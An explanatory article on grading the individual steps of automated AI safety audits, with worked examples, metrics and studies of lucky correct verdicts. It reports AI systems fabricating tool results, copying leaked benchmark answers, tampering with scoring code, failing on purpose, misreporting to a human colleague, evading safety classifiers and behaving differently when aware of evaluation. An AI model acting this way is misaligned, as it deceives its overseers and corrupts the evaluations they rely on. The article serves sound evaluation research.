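# Grading the Steps of Automated AI Safety Audits When Few Outcomes Are Labelled

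## What does an automated audit consist of, and why are its outcomes rarely labelled?

In an automated AI safety audit, one AI system, the auditor, does most of the work of investigating the safety-relevant behaviour of another, the target. Typical questions are whether the target deceives its users, helps with dangerous requests or pursues a goal that its developer never intended. The auditor talks to the target, sets up situations for it, reads the results and ends with a verdict on the target. The log is the full record of the audit, including the auditor's instructions, written reasoning, tool calls and their results, and report. A step is one gradable unit of the log, such as a test the auditor chose, a result it read or an inference it drew.

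An outcome label is trusted information on whether a verdict is correct, and a step label is trusted information on whether a particular step is sound. Developers publish the results of automated audits when they release a model, but those audits have almost no outcome labels, so there is rarely a known answer to check a verdict against.

### An invented audit

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chat model holds on to correct answers when users dispute them. The log of a short audit might run like this:

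1. The auditor chooses a hypothesis: the target gives up correct answers when a user objects.
2. It designs a probe, a test meant to bring out the suspected behaviour. The probe consists of 20 factual questions. After each correct answer a simulated user objects and adds that she is a specialist in the subject.
3. It runs the 20 conversations.
4. It reads the results and counts 12 conversations in which the target withdrew a correct answer.
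5. It revises the hypothesis. The objection and the claim to expertise came together every time, and the auditor now suspects that the claim to expertise is what moves the target.
6. It sets out to confirm this with a control: the same questions and the same objection, without the claim to expertise. The tool returns an error and no conversations. The auditor writes that in the control the target kept its answer almost every time. **(Faulty step.)**
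7. It reports its verdict: the target defers to people who call themselves experts, even when they are wrong.

Suppose the developer had trained this habit into the target to test the auditor. The verdict is then right, but step 6 is still seriously flawed because the log contains no control results. Twelve withdrawals out of 20 are equally consistent with a target that gives in to anyone who objects. With that target, the auditor could have taken the same seven steps to the same verdict and been wrong. A judge who knew only the right answer would give this auditor full marks, but comparing step 6 with the tool's output would reveal the fault even without that answer.

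### The work auditors do

Real audits are longer and messier. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described three auditing agents that together cover much of the work. An investigator agent pursues open-ended questions using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internal activity). An evaluation agent is given a behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and designs, codes, runs and analyses a test of how often the target model shows it. A red-teaming agent holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel to look for problems nobody specified beforehand, and leaves many possibly worrying transcripts for a human to review.

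Other tools divide the work in a similar way. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing command-line AI agents, describes two of them. In Petri, an auditor invents scenarios, simulates tool calls and questions the target over many turns to test a researcher's hypothesis. Bloom examines one particular behaviour in more depth.

Auditors also read transcripts, including those of ordinary work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety and capability report released with the model in July, gives results from monitoring the model's use inside the company. The monitoring caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions (a completion is one stretch of model output). It was part of an alignment assessment that also drew on reports from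 pilot users, a review of training data, an automated behavioural audit and outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute.

The behavioural audit is the largest part. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's method, an investigator model probes the target in simulated scenarios and a separate judge model scores the target's behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions. Each target goes through 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenario descriptions. The investigator can write the target's standing instructions, play the user, fake tool results and rewind a conversation to try a different approach. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic's September 2026 launch announcement for a later model, calls this audit "the most comprehensive alignment test we run".

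After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators. One of them, Transluce, will examine OpenAI's alignment evaluations for gaps, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Verdict, steps and auditor

Someone who receives an audit report can ask whether the verdict is true, whether the steps behind it are sound, and whether the auditor is trustworthy. The answers can differ, as in the invented audit, which reached a true verdict through an unsound step. A generally trustworthy auditor will sometimes misread a result, and a log with no visible errors can come from an untrustworthy one.

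The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to evaluate work in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. Suppose you want to know whether a string theory textbook written by some professors is accurate. Output-focused evaluation examines the book, while process-focused evaluation examines what produced it. When an AI does the work, the process includes the AI system and how its developers made it. Carlsmith observes that most real evaluation mixes the two, and that evidence about the process matters more when the output is harder to judge. For example, a reader who knows no physics must judge the textbook mostly by who the professors are and how they worked.

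The output of an audit is its verdict. The steps are part of the process behind the verdict, but each one is also a small output that a person, a program or another language model can check against the rest of the log. Grading steps is attractive because a grader can usually see whether, for example, a control run returned any data, even when no one can yet tell whether the target has a hidden flaw. Good grades for the steps still don't guarantee a correct verdict, since the auditor may never have tried the probe that mattered, and the log contains only the reasoning that the auditor wrote down.

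Deciding whether to trust the auditor as a system means using its behaviour where people can check its output to predict its behaviour where nobody can. Carlsmith calls this a question about generalisation. He points out that people often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research, but such evidence may be harder to get for an AI system.

People who act on audit results have begun to ask for the auditing agents themselves to be evaluated. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, built a system in which AI agents propose attacks on a shopping assistant, flag its failures and draft reports. They then interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in online commerce. The practitioners wanted to know when the attack generator's strategies had last been updated, whether those strategies matched current jailbreaks (ways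 of talking a model out of its restrictions) and whether its prompts were converging on an average. One of them said of the change in the profession, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." Park and colleagues add that when a team repeats an audit and finds fewer failures, the target may have improved, or the attack generator may be out of date. Four interviews in e-commerce are weak evidence of how common this demand is among people who audit frontier models, but the reason for it applies to them too, because it depends only on the auditor changing between audits.

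### Why outcome labels are scarce

To label a verdict, someone has to know the truth about the target from a source other than the audit. For a real model there is usually no such source, because the developer commissions the audit to find flaws it doesn't know about. Anthropic sums up the resulting problem as "Did our audit catch everything?" Researchers can get around this by training a known flaw, a planted behaviour, into a target, though Anthropic cautions that artificial flaws may not resemble those in real models.

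A clean verdict is especially hard to label. A human can check a reported flaw by reading the transcripts and trying to reproduce it, but when an auditor reports nothing, more searching that also finds nothing adds only a little evidence. For example, if a flaw appears independently in one session out of 10,000, the chance that 2,300 sessions all miss it is 0.9999 to the power of 2,300, or about 79%. Auditors do better when they pick scenarios that are likely to provoke the flaw, but then the result depends on whether they picked the right ones. Anthropic acknowledges on its alignment blog that when models fail at different rates, part of the reason may be that the researchers did not find the version of the setup most likely to make a given model fail.

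The target may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's own report on an experiment in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representations linked to awareness of being evaluated. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour in the automated audits then rose modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, which makes a clean verdict somewhat less reassuring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that some context-specific misalignment may be harder to find than it expects.

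Later events provide some evidence about whether an audit's conclusion was right, but slowly and in fragments. Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5 put overall alignment risk at "very low". Six days later, the company reported the first of a series of incidents in which its models had gone out of bounds during cybersecurity evaluations. By 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk "low rather than very low" and gave those disclosures as the reason. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, including a model that submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic considers these much less severe than the earlier incidents. All of these events are hard to treat as outcome labels, because an incident shows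 that a model did a particular thing on a particular day, not whether a judgement of "very low" risk was mistaken when the company made it. A month without incidents doesn't show that the judgement was right, either.

Even a perfect source of truth would yield few labels, because each model gives only a few independent outcomes. The 2,300 sessions of a behavioural audit all concern one target. If an auditor has a blind spot for that target's one serious flaw, running it again mostly repeats the same miss. The developer's next model may add little independent evidence, because it often shares much of its training with the last. Independent outcomes are scarce even when researchers plant the behaviours themselves. Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, released 56 models with planted behaviours for testing auditors, but the models share 14 behaviours, so an auditor that is good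 at finding one of them is credited for it several times.

The remaining option is to ask experts, who are slow and few. Anthropic says it is nearly impossible to recruit enough expert human auditors for statistically meaningful results, and an auditor who has solved a test case can't be tested on it again because they know the answer. When Anthropic audited OpenAI's models in 2025, its automated auditing agent was the most labour-intensive part of the exercise. Outside reviewers have limited time and are often answering a different question. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, had 10 business days of access to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. It examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic and explicitly did not attempt to assess the model's alignment properties, so its report contains no outcome label for the model's alignment audit.

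Human judgement can also lose its independence when people see the machine's opinion first. Park and colleagues also had 71 students, most of them new to red-teaming, audit the shopping assistant with and without AI help. Of 160 reports that an AI agent drafted, the students submitted 150 unedited. The failure-detecting agent flagged 275 of 310 exchanges, and the students chose the same failure category as the agent in 264 of those 275. Yet they counted only 51 of the 310 attacks as successful. Some complained that the agent flagged harmless exchanges, which may explain part of the difference between the 275 flags and the 51 successes, but the study had no independent judgement of the conversations to check this. Experienced reviewers might defer less, but a label that a person gives after reading the automated auditor's draft is still weak evidence that the draft is correct.

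### Measuring a grader when labels exist

A step grader (the person, program or model that judges the steps in a log) can go wrong by missing a faulty step or by flagging a sound one. Sensitivity is the share of faulty steps that it flags. Specificity is the share of sound steps that it leaves unflagged. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. Take 200 steps with trusted labels, 20 faulty and 180 sound, and an invented grader with these counts:

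| | Faulty steps | Sound steps | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 162 | 168 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Sensitivity is 14/20, or 70%, and specificity is 162/180, or 90%, so balanced accuracy is 80%. Plain accuracy, the share of all steps that the grader judges correctly, is 176/200, or 88%. Plain accuracy is misleading here because a grader that never flags anything would score 90% by being right about all 180 sound steps. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as a coin toss. A reviewer who checked the 32 flagged steps would find that 18 of them are sound.

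Sensitivity and specificity also apply to an auditor's verdicts, with flawed and clean targets in place of faulty and sound steps. Researchers can measure sensitivity by making targets with known flaws, but measuring specificity requires targets known to be clean, and nobody has a way to certify that a real model is clean.

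## How can a correct verdict hide faulty steps?

In the hypothetical audit, the auditor made up a control result that happened to match what a working control would have shown. A verdict can be right for bad reasons in several other ways, and AI systems have shown most of them in fields where answers are easier to check than in an audit.

### Routes to a lucky verdict

In the simplest case, the auditor guesses. An auditor that has learned nothing about a target will still be right some of the time about whether it has a hidden flaw. A guess can also look like reasoning. For example, an auditor might see the same behaviour on three prompts and state a rule about all users that happens to be true.

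Two errors can cancel out. Suppose an auditor must report a flaw if the target fails more than 10 of 20 conversations. The target fails 12, but the auditor counts 9, misremembers the threshold as 8, and correctly reports a flaw. A later step can also remove a single error. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model computes x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x, so the final answer is still correct.

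An auditor can also reach a correct verdict by coming across the answer. In a test with a planted behaviour, a file name or a published paper might reveal that behaviour. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes web-browsing agents that were supposed to research factual questions. The agents found the benchmark's dataset on a public site, noted in their reasoning that it was a benchmark for testing AI systems, and copied the answers.

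A model can sometimes get the right answer from memory. Mang and colleagues made a small maths model answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems where the model, when allowed to reason, had jumped to the right answer with no derivation (the "miracle steps" of their title). It was 63% for problems where the model had reached the right answer through other kinds of flawed reasoning. They think memorised answers probably explain part of this, but the evidence is correlational. An auditor might similarly remember a paper that describes the flaw it is looking for.

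A model can skip a check and still get the right answer. The most common fault that Mang and colleagues found in the small model's correct answers was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. This accounted for 34 of 131 instances. AI agents also skip required steps. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave research agents a multi-step question about Formula One results and a checklist that required a code interpreter for the final sum. GPT-4.1 added up the points without one and got the right total. On the same question, o3-mini fabricated a code interpreter run and got the total wrong. If the total had been right, a grader who looked only at answers would have missed the fabrication.

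An auditor can also work carefully and still get the verdict wrong. Suppose a target shows a flaw in 5% of conversations. An auditor that picks sensible prompts, runs 20 conversations and reads them all correctly will miss the flaw about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), because it never appears. If the auditor then calls the target clean, it is wrong mainly through bad luck. A strict grader might still fault that last step, because 20 clean conversations can't support such a strong claim.

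Real examples are seldom this pure. In the Formula One test, GPT-4.1-mini had the highest score for following the procedure, 97 out of 100, but it made a late reasoning error and gave a wrong answer. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) compared engineering solutions with reference solutions that give every intermediate value. When the four weakest of its eleven models got the final answer wrong, they still stated 46% to 59% of those values. Up to 25% of these models' wrong solutions contained all of them. Something went wrong in each of those solutions, but a score of zero would ignore the intermediate values they got right.

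### How many correct verdicts are lucky?

The answer depends on how often audits are sound and on how easily an unsound audit lands on the right verdict. Let *s* be the share of audits that are sound, and assume for simplicity that a sound audit is always right. Let *g* be the chance that an unsound audit is right anyway. The share of audits with a correct verdict is then *s* + (1 − *s*)*g*, and the share of those correct verdicts that come from unsound audits is

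(1 − *s*)*g* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*g*).

Suppose 60 of 100 audits have sound steps, and all 60 reach the correct verdict. If the verdict is a yes or a no and unsound audits are right half the time, 20 of the 40 unsound audits are also correct, so 25% of the 80 correct verdicts come from unsound audits. If the verdict is open-ended, such as a description of the flaw, unsound audits might be right only 5% of the time. Then 2 of the 62 correct verdicts, or about 3%, come from unsound audits.

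Open-ended verdicts lose most of this advantage when the auditor gets several tries. Suppose the auditor may submit ten hypotheses, and the developer counts the audit as a success if any of them matches. If each is an independent guess with a 5% chance of matching, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the unsound share of correct verdicts rises to about 21%. The table gives the unsound share for better and worse auditors.

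| Share of audits that are sound | Yes/no verdict (*g* = 50%) | Open-ended, one guess (*g* = 5%) | Open-ended, ten guesses (*g* ≈ 40%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 54% | 10% | 48% |
| 60% | 25% | 3% | 21% |
| 90% | 5% | 0.6% | 4% |

A correct verdict is therefore the weakest evidence of sound work when the auditor is poor. The figures also understate the problem because they assume that sound audits are always right. If sound audits were right only 80% of the time, the share of correct verdicts that come from faulty audits in the yes/no example would rise from 25% to 29%.

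The 5% figure may be too low for tests with planted behaviours. AuditBench has 14 of them, so an auditor that knew the list and picked one at random would be right 7% of the time. If it made ten different picks, they would include the right behaviour 71% of the time.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same expression, *s* + (1 − *s*)*g*, for the average reward of a model trained only on final answers. That reward can rise because the model reasons better or because it gets lucky more often, and the reward doesn't show which. One of the paper's examples is a puzzle about four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, one of which is counterfeit. The model starts by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. Those two sides wouldn't balance even if every coin were genuine, so the deductions that follow have no support. The model's final answer,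 two weighings, is still correct.

### Measured rates in mathematics and engineering

None of the rates in this section come from safety audits. They show that success despite faulty steps is common elsewhere, and what the measured rate depends on.

The most careful human labelling is in mathematics. For *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues had two reasoning models from early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, solve 146 competition problems with definite answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience then checked the reasoning with the official solutions at hand, and each label went through three rounds of review. The models got 117 answers right (80%), but only 58 of those (49.6%) had sound reasoning. None of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had a sound solution.

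These counts also give a value for *g*. The students judged 88 of the 146 solutions unsound, and 59 of those 88 (67%) had the right answer. Lucky success was therefore not rare, even though the answers were open-ended, which rules out blind guessing as the explanation. A more plausible explanation is that many unsound solutions were partly right, with the model spotting a pattern, testing a few cases and stating the correct answer without proving it. The standard is also strict, since a single unjustified step makes the whole solution unsound.

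Stronger models reach correct answers through flawed reasoning less often, but they still do it. Mang and colleagues gave leading models of 2025 a set of 32 questions. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The researchers chose these questions because every correct answer from their small model had flawed reasoning, so the figures are not base rates.

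The researchers also trained the small model on final answers alone and let it try each problem in a competition set 1,024 times. It produced at least one correct answer for about 58% of the problems, but at least one correct answer with valid reasoning for only 26.7%. So for more than half of the problems it answered correctly, every correct answer came from flawed reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the reasoning, after the researchers had found that its judgements agreed well with those of human experts. A developer who reruns an auditor until it finds the planted flaw will probably see a milder version of the same effect.

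Ye and colleagues report a lower rate for another small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with flawed reasoning in 26.28% of its correct answers. Claude judged the reasoning, so this is weaker evidence than expert labels. A physics study also examines correct answers with faulty reasoning, but it mainly tests whether language models can find the faults.

The engineering figures are much lower. Gull and colleagues ran a program that recomputes each calculation a solution displays and flags any result that doesn't follow from the numbers beside it. For the five models with the best final answers, the program flagged at least one slip in 0.6% to 14.3% of correct answers. Across all eleven models, the rate reached 23.2%. A domain expert reviewed 189 of the flags and confirmed 171.

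But the program looks for only one kind of fault. On a separate set of solutions that experts had labelled step by step, the program and a language-model judge together found only 36% of the faulty steps in solutions with correct answers. When the researchers planted 60 misstated rules behind correct answers, their rule-based checks caught none, and four language-model judges labelled at most about a third as errors. The rate also depends on how much arithmetic a model writes out. The model with the 23.2% rate wrote out about ten checkable calculations per solution, while the one with the 0.6% rate wrote out about three.

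Averaging 0.6% and 50% wouldn't give a sound estimate for audits, because the two figures count different faults. The mathematicians counted every gap in a proof, whereas the engineering program counted only arithmetic errors. Some faults in a proof also aren't faults in an audit. Inferring a general rule from a few cases is an error in a proof, but an auditor has no other way to learn about a target, so what matters is whether it ran enough cases. How many are enough depends on what should count as a faulty step.

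### Corrupt success in customer service

Work with tools and a written procedure is closer to an audit. τ-bench is a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from a simulated customer, looks things up in a database and has to follow a company policy. Its score depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the right state. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models on its airline and retail tasks, four times per task, and had GPT-5 judge the full transcripts on six points:

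- whether the agent reported retrieved data correctly
- whether it stated the policy correctly
- whether its actions complied with the policy
- whether it had done what it claimed to have done
- whether it respected the user's stated wishes
- whether it answered the user's questions

The paper calls a run a "corrupt success" if it passes the benchmark but fails on any of these points. About 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt, compared with 76% of Mistral-Large-3's in retail and 78% in the airline tasks. Kimi-K2-Thinking fell in between. Excluding corrupt successes also changed the ranking of models. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68% to 61% on the ordinary score, but lost by 16% to 27% after the exclusion.

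In one of GPT-5's cases, the agent passed even though it misled the human colleague who took over. A customer with a delayed flight claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her membership as "regular", but then handed the case over with a summary that called her a Gold member and asked for an exception. The benchmark gave full marks because it checked only that the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged. An auditor makes the same kind of error when its report gives a different result from its tool output.

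The researchers read all 131 runs in the airline tasks that the judge, GPT-5, had flagged as corrupt successes, and confirmed 124 of them (95%). The flags were usually right, but the check didn't measure how many corrupt successes GPT-5 missed, so the true rates could be higher. GPT-5 also graded its own runs. Its flags were about as accurate there as for the other two models, but the check couldn't determine whether it missed more faults in its own runs.

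The rates also depend on treating all violations alike. A run that misstates a baggage allowance counts as corrupt, just as one that invents a flight does. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their method misses bad reasoning that never shows in what the agent says or does.

For safety audits, the checks are more useful than the rates. An audit log contains both the tool output and the auditor's statements about it, so a grader can compare them in the same way. The policy checks can be used only where someone has written down how the audit should be done.

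### When the outcome label is wrong

The right answer is often not fixed, although we have treated it that way so far. In another of the airline cases, the agent correctly refused to cancel or change a simulated customer's ticket and offered to book her a new one, which the policy allowed. She agreed, but her message also contained the signal that ends the conversation, so the agent never made the booking. The benchmark scored this as a success because its answer key expected no change to the database. The agent would have failed if it had completed the booking.

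Kirgis and colleagues looked for errors in the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. They started with tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones, and used these to write instructions for two language-model judges. They then checked every task by hand. Half of the tasks had errors or ambiguities. The answer key conflicted with the policy in nine tasks, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the database or the grading was wrong in the other eight.

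Excluding those tasks raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. The score estimates the share of tasks on which an agent would succeed five times out of five. The two averages imply that the models scored under 2% on the faulty tasks. Removing tasks that nearly every model fails would raise the average whether or not the tasks were faulty, so the evidence that they were faulty comes from the manual check rather than the higher score.

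That check is also uncertain. A team at Amazon had separately examined the same 50 tasks and flagged 24 of them. For nine of the 50, the two teams disagreed about whether the answer key was usable.

The nine policy conflicts may also inflate the figures for corrupt success. An agent can pass one of these tasks only by breaking the written policy, so the pass will be labelled corrupt in a procedural check. If Cao and colleagues used a version of the benchmark with the same conflicts, some of the corruption they found was due to errors in the answer key. The effect is probably small, because agents seldom passed the faulty tasks consistently.

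Planted behaviours could produce wrong labels in a similar way. The training meant to plant a flaw may not have worked, in which case an auditor that finds nothing is right but gets no credit. The training may also have caused a second, unintended flaw, and an auditor that reports it is right, but its report counts as a miss. In both cases, someone has to read the log to discover that the label is wrong.

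### What else a pass/fail score leaves out

Wrong labels are one of several problems with relying on a score alone. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of logs from agent benchmarks, compared their findings with published reports from METR, the UK AI Security Institute and other evaluators, and sorted the problems by the question that a score alone leaves unanswered. The last column of the table adds possible counterparts in an audit.

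| Question | What pass/fail scores concealed in agent tests | Possible counterpart in an audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the score reflect ability? | Agents looked up answers, tampered with scoring code or failed on purpose; missing tools and faulty graders made capable agents fail | The auditor reads the planted flaw in a file name, or a broken tool keeps it from finding the flaw |
| Does the ability carry over to real use? | Software maintainers would have rejected about half of the coding solutions that passed a benchmark's tests | The auditor finds crude planted flaws and misses subtle real ones |
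| Was the route acceptable? | Agents charged or refunded customers more than double the correct amount; a model considered failing on purpose before it answered honestly | The auditor deletes awkward results on the way to a correct verdict |

Scoring errors can understate performance as well as overstate it. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks that METR uses, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. Overly strict grading in a benchmark on reproducing research lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about as much.

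Evaluators also have to choose how to score runs in which the agent cheated. Suppose an agent does 100 test runs. It solves the task in 40, tampers with the scoring code in 20 and fails in 40. Its success rate is 60% if the evaluator accepts the tampered runs, 40% if the evaluator counts them as failures and 50% if the evaluator excludes them. An evaluator who hasn't read the logs will report 60% without knowing that the agent tampered with any runs.

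### The objection that only outcomes matter

Kirgis and colleagues argue that how an auditor reaches its verdicts matters even when it keeps getting them right. They say that looking only at the verdicts confuses evaluation with deployment, because the purpose of a test is to predict how an agent will behave later. An unexpected shortcut may be a sign of skill, but if it depends on some feature of the test, it may not work with different tools, settings or models. Evaluators can test directly for a particular danger, but only if they have thought of it.

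The objection is correct as long as nothing changes. If an auditor was right about 80 of 100 targets, we can predict without reading its logs that it will be right on roughly 80% of further targets of the same kind, however it reached its verdicts.

Real targets differ from test targets, though. Suppose the auditor whose audits are sound 60% of the time reports a flaw in every unsound audit. If half of the test targets are flawed, the unsound audits are right half the time and the auditor scores 80%. If only 2% of the real models it audits have the flaw, the unsound audits are right 2% of the time, overall accuracy drops to about 61%, and 39 of every 100 audits are false alarms. The test score didn't reveal this problem, but a grader who had read the steps could have seen that in 40% of the audits the verdict didn't follow from the evidence.

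Some evidence suggests that logs contain this kind of information. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 τ-bench tasks that had passed their check and in which the simulated customer pushes the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal scores on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. That difference would matter to an airline whose customers often argue. However, the comparison is small, and nobody checked whether the difference held in real use.

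Good procedure doesn't guarantee good outcomes either. In the study by Gritta and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini followed the required steps much better than o3-mini on 15 questions from a public benchmark, with compliance scores of 70 and 44, but it answered five questions correctly and o3-mini answered six. A one-question difference means little, and some agents could find leaked answers to this benchmark online. On five new questions, GPT-4.1-mini got three right and o3-mini two, but five questions are also too few to support a conclusion. How well step grades predict later verdicts remains an empirical question, and the answer may depend on which steps the grader checks.

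The objection also requires counting correct verdicts, which evaluators can rarely do for real targets. So even someone who cares only about outcomes has to judge most auditors by what is in the log.

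## What should count as a step, and what makes one faulty?

The share of faulty steps in an audit depends on how the grader divides the log into steps and which mistakes count. In another invented audit, a developer wants to know whether a coding assistant changes software tests that it can't pass and hides the changes from the user.

1. The auditor gives the target 10 programs with simple bugs. The target fixes all 10 and leaves the tests alone. The auditor writes that the bugs were too easy to tempt the target, and drops this probe.
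2. It gives the target 20 programs whose tests contradict the written specification, so no correct program can pass them.
3. It skims the results and writes that the target edited the tests in 11 programs.
4. It compares the files before and after with a short script, finds edits in 9 programs and corrects the count.
5. It concludes that the target edits tests to hide its failures. But the log also contains the target's closing messages, and in 6 of the 9 cases the target told the user about the edit.
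6. It reports that the target secretly changed the tests in 9 of 20 programs and kept doing so when users forbade it. The log contains no run in which a user forbade anything.

### Four sizes of step

The simplest unit is a tool call, such as the script in step 4. The software that runs the audit records each call with its inputs and result, so a grader can check what ran and what it returned without relying on the auditor's account. In this audit, though, every tool call worked, and the faults are in what the auditor wrote between the calls.

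A reasoning passage is the text between tool calls, where misread results and weak inferences appear. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) treats each agent message, including its reasoning and any tool calls, as one step. Human experts labelled all 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by five models on question-answering and tool-use tasks.

An atomic claim is a statement small enough to check on its own. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) used this unit to grade AI agents on 230 financial requests that have no reference answer. A language model split each response into claims and left out forecasts, opinions and descriptions of the agent's own procedure. Splitting lets a grader mark the true and false parts of a sentence separately. For example, "The target secretly changed the tests in 9 of 20 programs" contains a true claim about the changes and a claim about secrecy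 that is false in six cases.

A grader that checks an audit claim by claim won't notice when the auditor skips an important control, because the auditor makes no claim about it. To catch the omission, the grader has to look at a whole phase of the audit. Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into inputs (everything the agent receives before it acts), execution (its reasoning, actions and their results) and outputs (what it submits and how that is scored). They point out that answering some questions requires looking at more than one phase. For example, a grader can't tell whether an agent cheated without knowing its instructions.

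The choice of unit can also change the reported error rate. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, only 0.62% of the claims by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were both unsupported by the log and refuted by outside evidence. But 41.7% of its responses, which averaged 127 claims each, contained at least one such claim. For an audit, it probably makes sense to grade messages and tool calls during the investigation, grade the final report claim by claim, and check for omissions once per phase.

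### The first fault, every fault or the decisive one

Labelling only the first faulty step takes the least work and keeps long logs from dominating the score. But in the invented audit, that step is the miscount in step 3, which the auditor corrected immediately and which didn't affect the verdict.

Labelling every faulty step also catches the bad inference and the false report, but the resulting error rates are harder to compare. Fan and colleagues found that the small model Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate of the five models they tested but a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to stop early on hard tasks, so it had less time to make mistakes. An auditor that gives up after two probes could similarly look careful only because it stopped early.

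Finding the first fault is also harder than judging steps in general. Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as graders. The best one matched the human label on 81.6% of steps, but it agreed with the humans on which step was the first fault, or that there was none, in only 65.8% of runs. Human experts don't always agree on the exact faulty step either.

A step is decisive if the verdict would have been different without it. A grader can test for this by replacing the step with a sound version and letting the auditor continue from there. Auditors are partly random, so the test takes many repeats. Suppose the auditor reports secret editing in 18 of 20 continuations from the original step 5, but in only 3 of 20 from a version that counts the target's disclosures. The faulty inference in step 5 then clearly affected the verdict. The method can fail when two faults would each have produced the verdict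 alone, because correcting only one leaves the verdict unchanged.

Someone deciding whether to rely on a verdict mostly needs to know which step was decisive, while comparing auditors requires finding every faulty step, because a slip that was harmless in one audit may not be in the next. Finding the first fault is most useful when every later step depends on it, as in many mathematical proofs. But an audit often consists of several separate probes, and a mistake in one needn't affect the others.

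### Dead ends and repaired mistakes

Step 1 revealed nothing about the target, but it was reasonable to try. If graders mark such steps as faulty, developers who select auditors by grade will end up with auditors that explore less.

Fan and colleagues avoid this with three labels. A step gets +1 if it is correct and useful, 0 if it is reasonable but adds little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Following a valid web address that returns an error gets 0, but repeating a failed action unchanged gets −1. Finding and correcting an earlier mistake gets +1.

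After a mistake, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent fixes the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. Suppose an auditor miscounts at step 3 of a 10-step audit and uses the wrong number from then on. Eight steps are faulty under this rule, but only one would be if each step were judged on its own. If the auditor corrects the count at step 5, only steps 3 and 4 are faulty.

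Zhou and colleagues do nearly the opposite, grouping errors that share a root cause and deducting points once per group. That seems fairer for comparing auditors, because an early error loses an auditor no more points in a long audit than in a short one. Fan and colleagues' rule is better for deciding which parts of a log to discard.

Fan and colleagues also tested whether their rule helps when a language model's grades are used to choose the best of eight attempts at a question. Removing the rule lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 50.9% with one grader and from 58.5% to 52.8% with another, but raised it from 49.1% to 52.8% with a third. These percentages all fit a test of 53 questions, so the changes would be only seven, three and two questions, which is too few to settle whether the rule helps.

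Audits need two additions to these rules. First, the report should include dead ends, because they are results too. If nine good probes find nothing and the tenth finds the behaviour, the report should mention all ten, and leaving out the dead ends is a fault. In the invented audit this omission is minor, because the easy bugs could not have revealed the behaviour. Second, a grader should record repaired mistakes separately. The miscount doesn't weaken the verdict, but it helps estimate how often this auditor misreads results.

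### Five questions for an audit log

The following rubric covers the main ways in which an audit can go wrong.

| Question | What counts as a fault | The invented audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could the probe reveal the behaviour? | The auditor draws a conclusion from a probe to which flawed and sound targets would respond alike | Step 1 could not, but the auditor drew no conclusion from it; step 2 could |
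| Did the auditor read the result correctly? | A count, quotation or error message differs from the tool output | Not in step 3; repaired in step 4 |
| Does the inference follow? | The results, read correctly, don't support the conclusion | No: the target disclosed 6 of the 9 edits |
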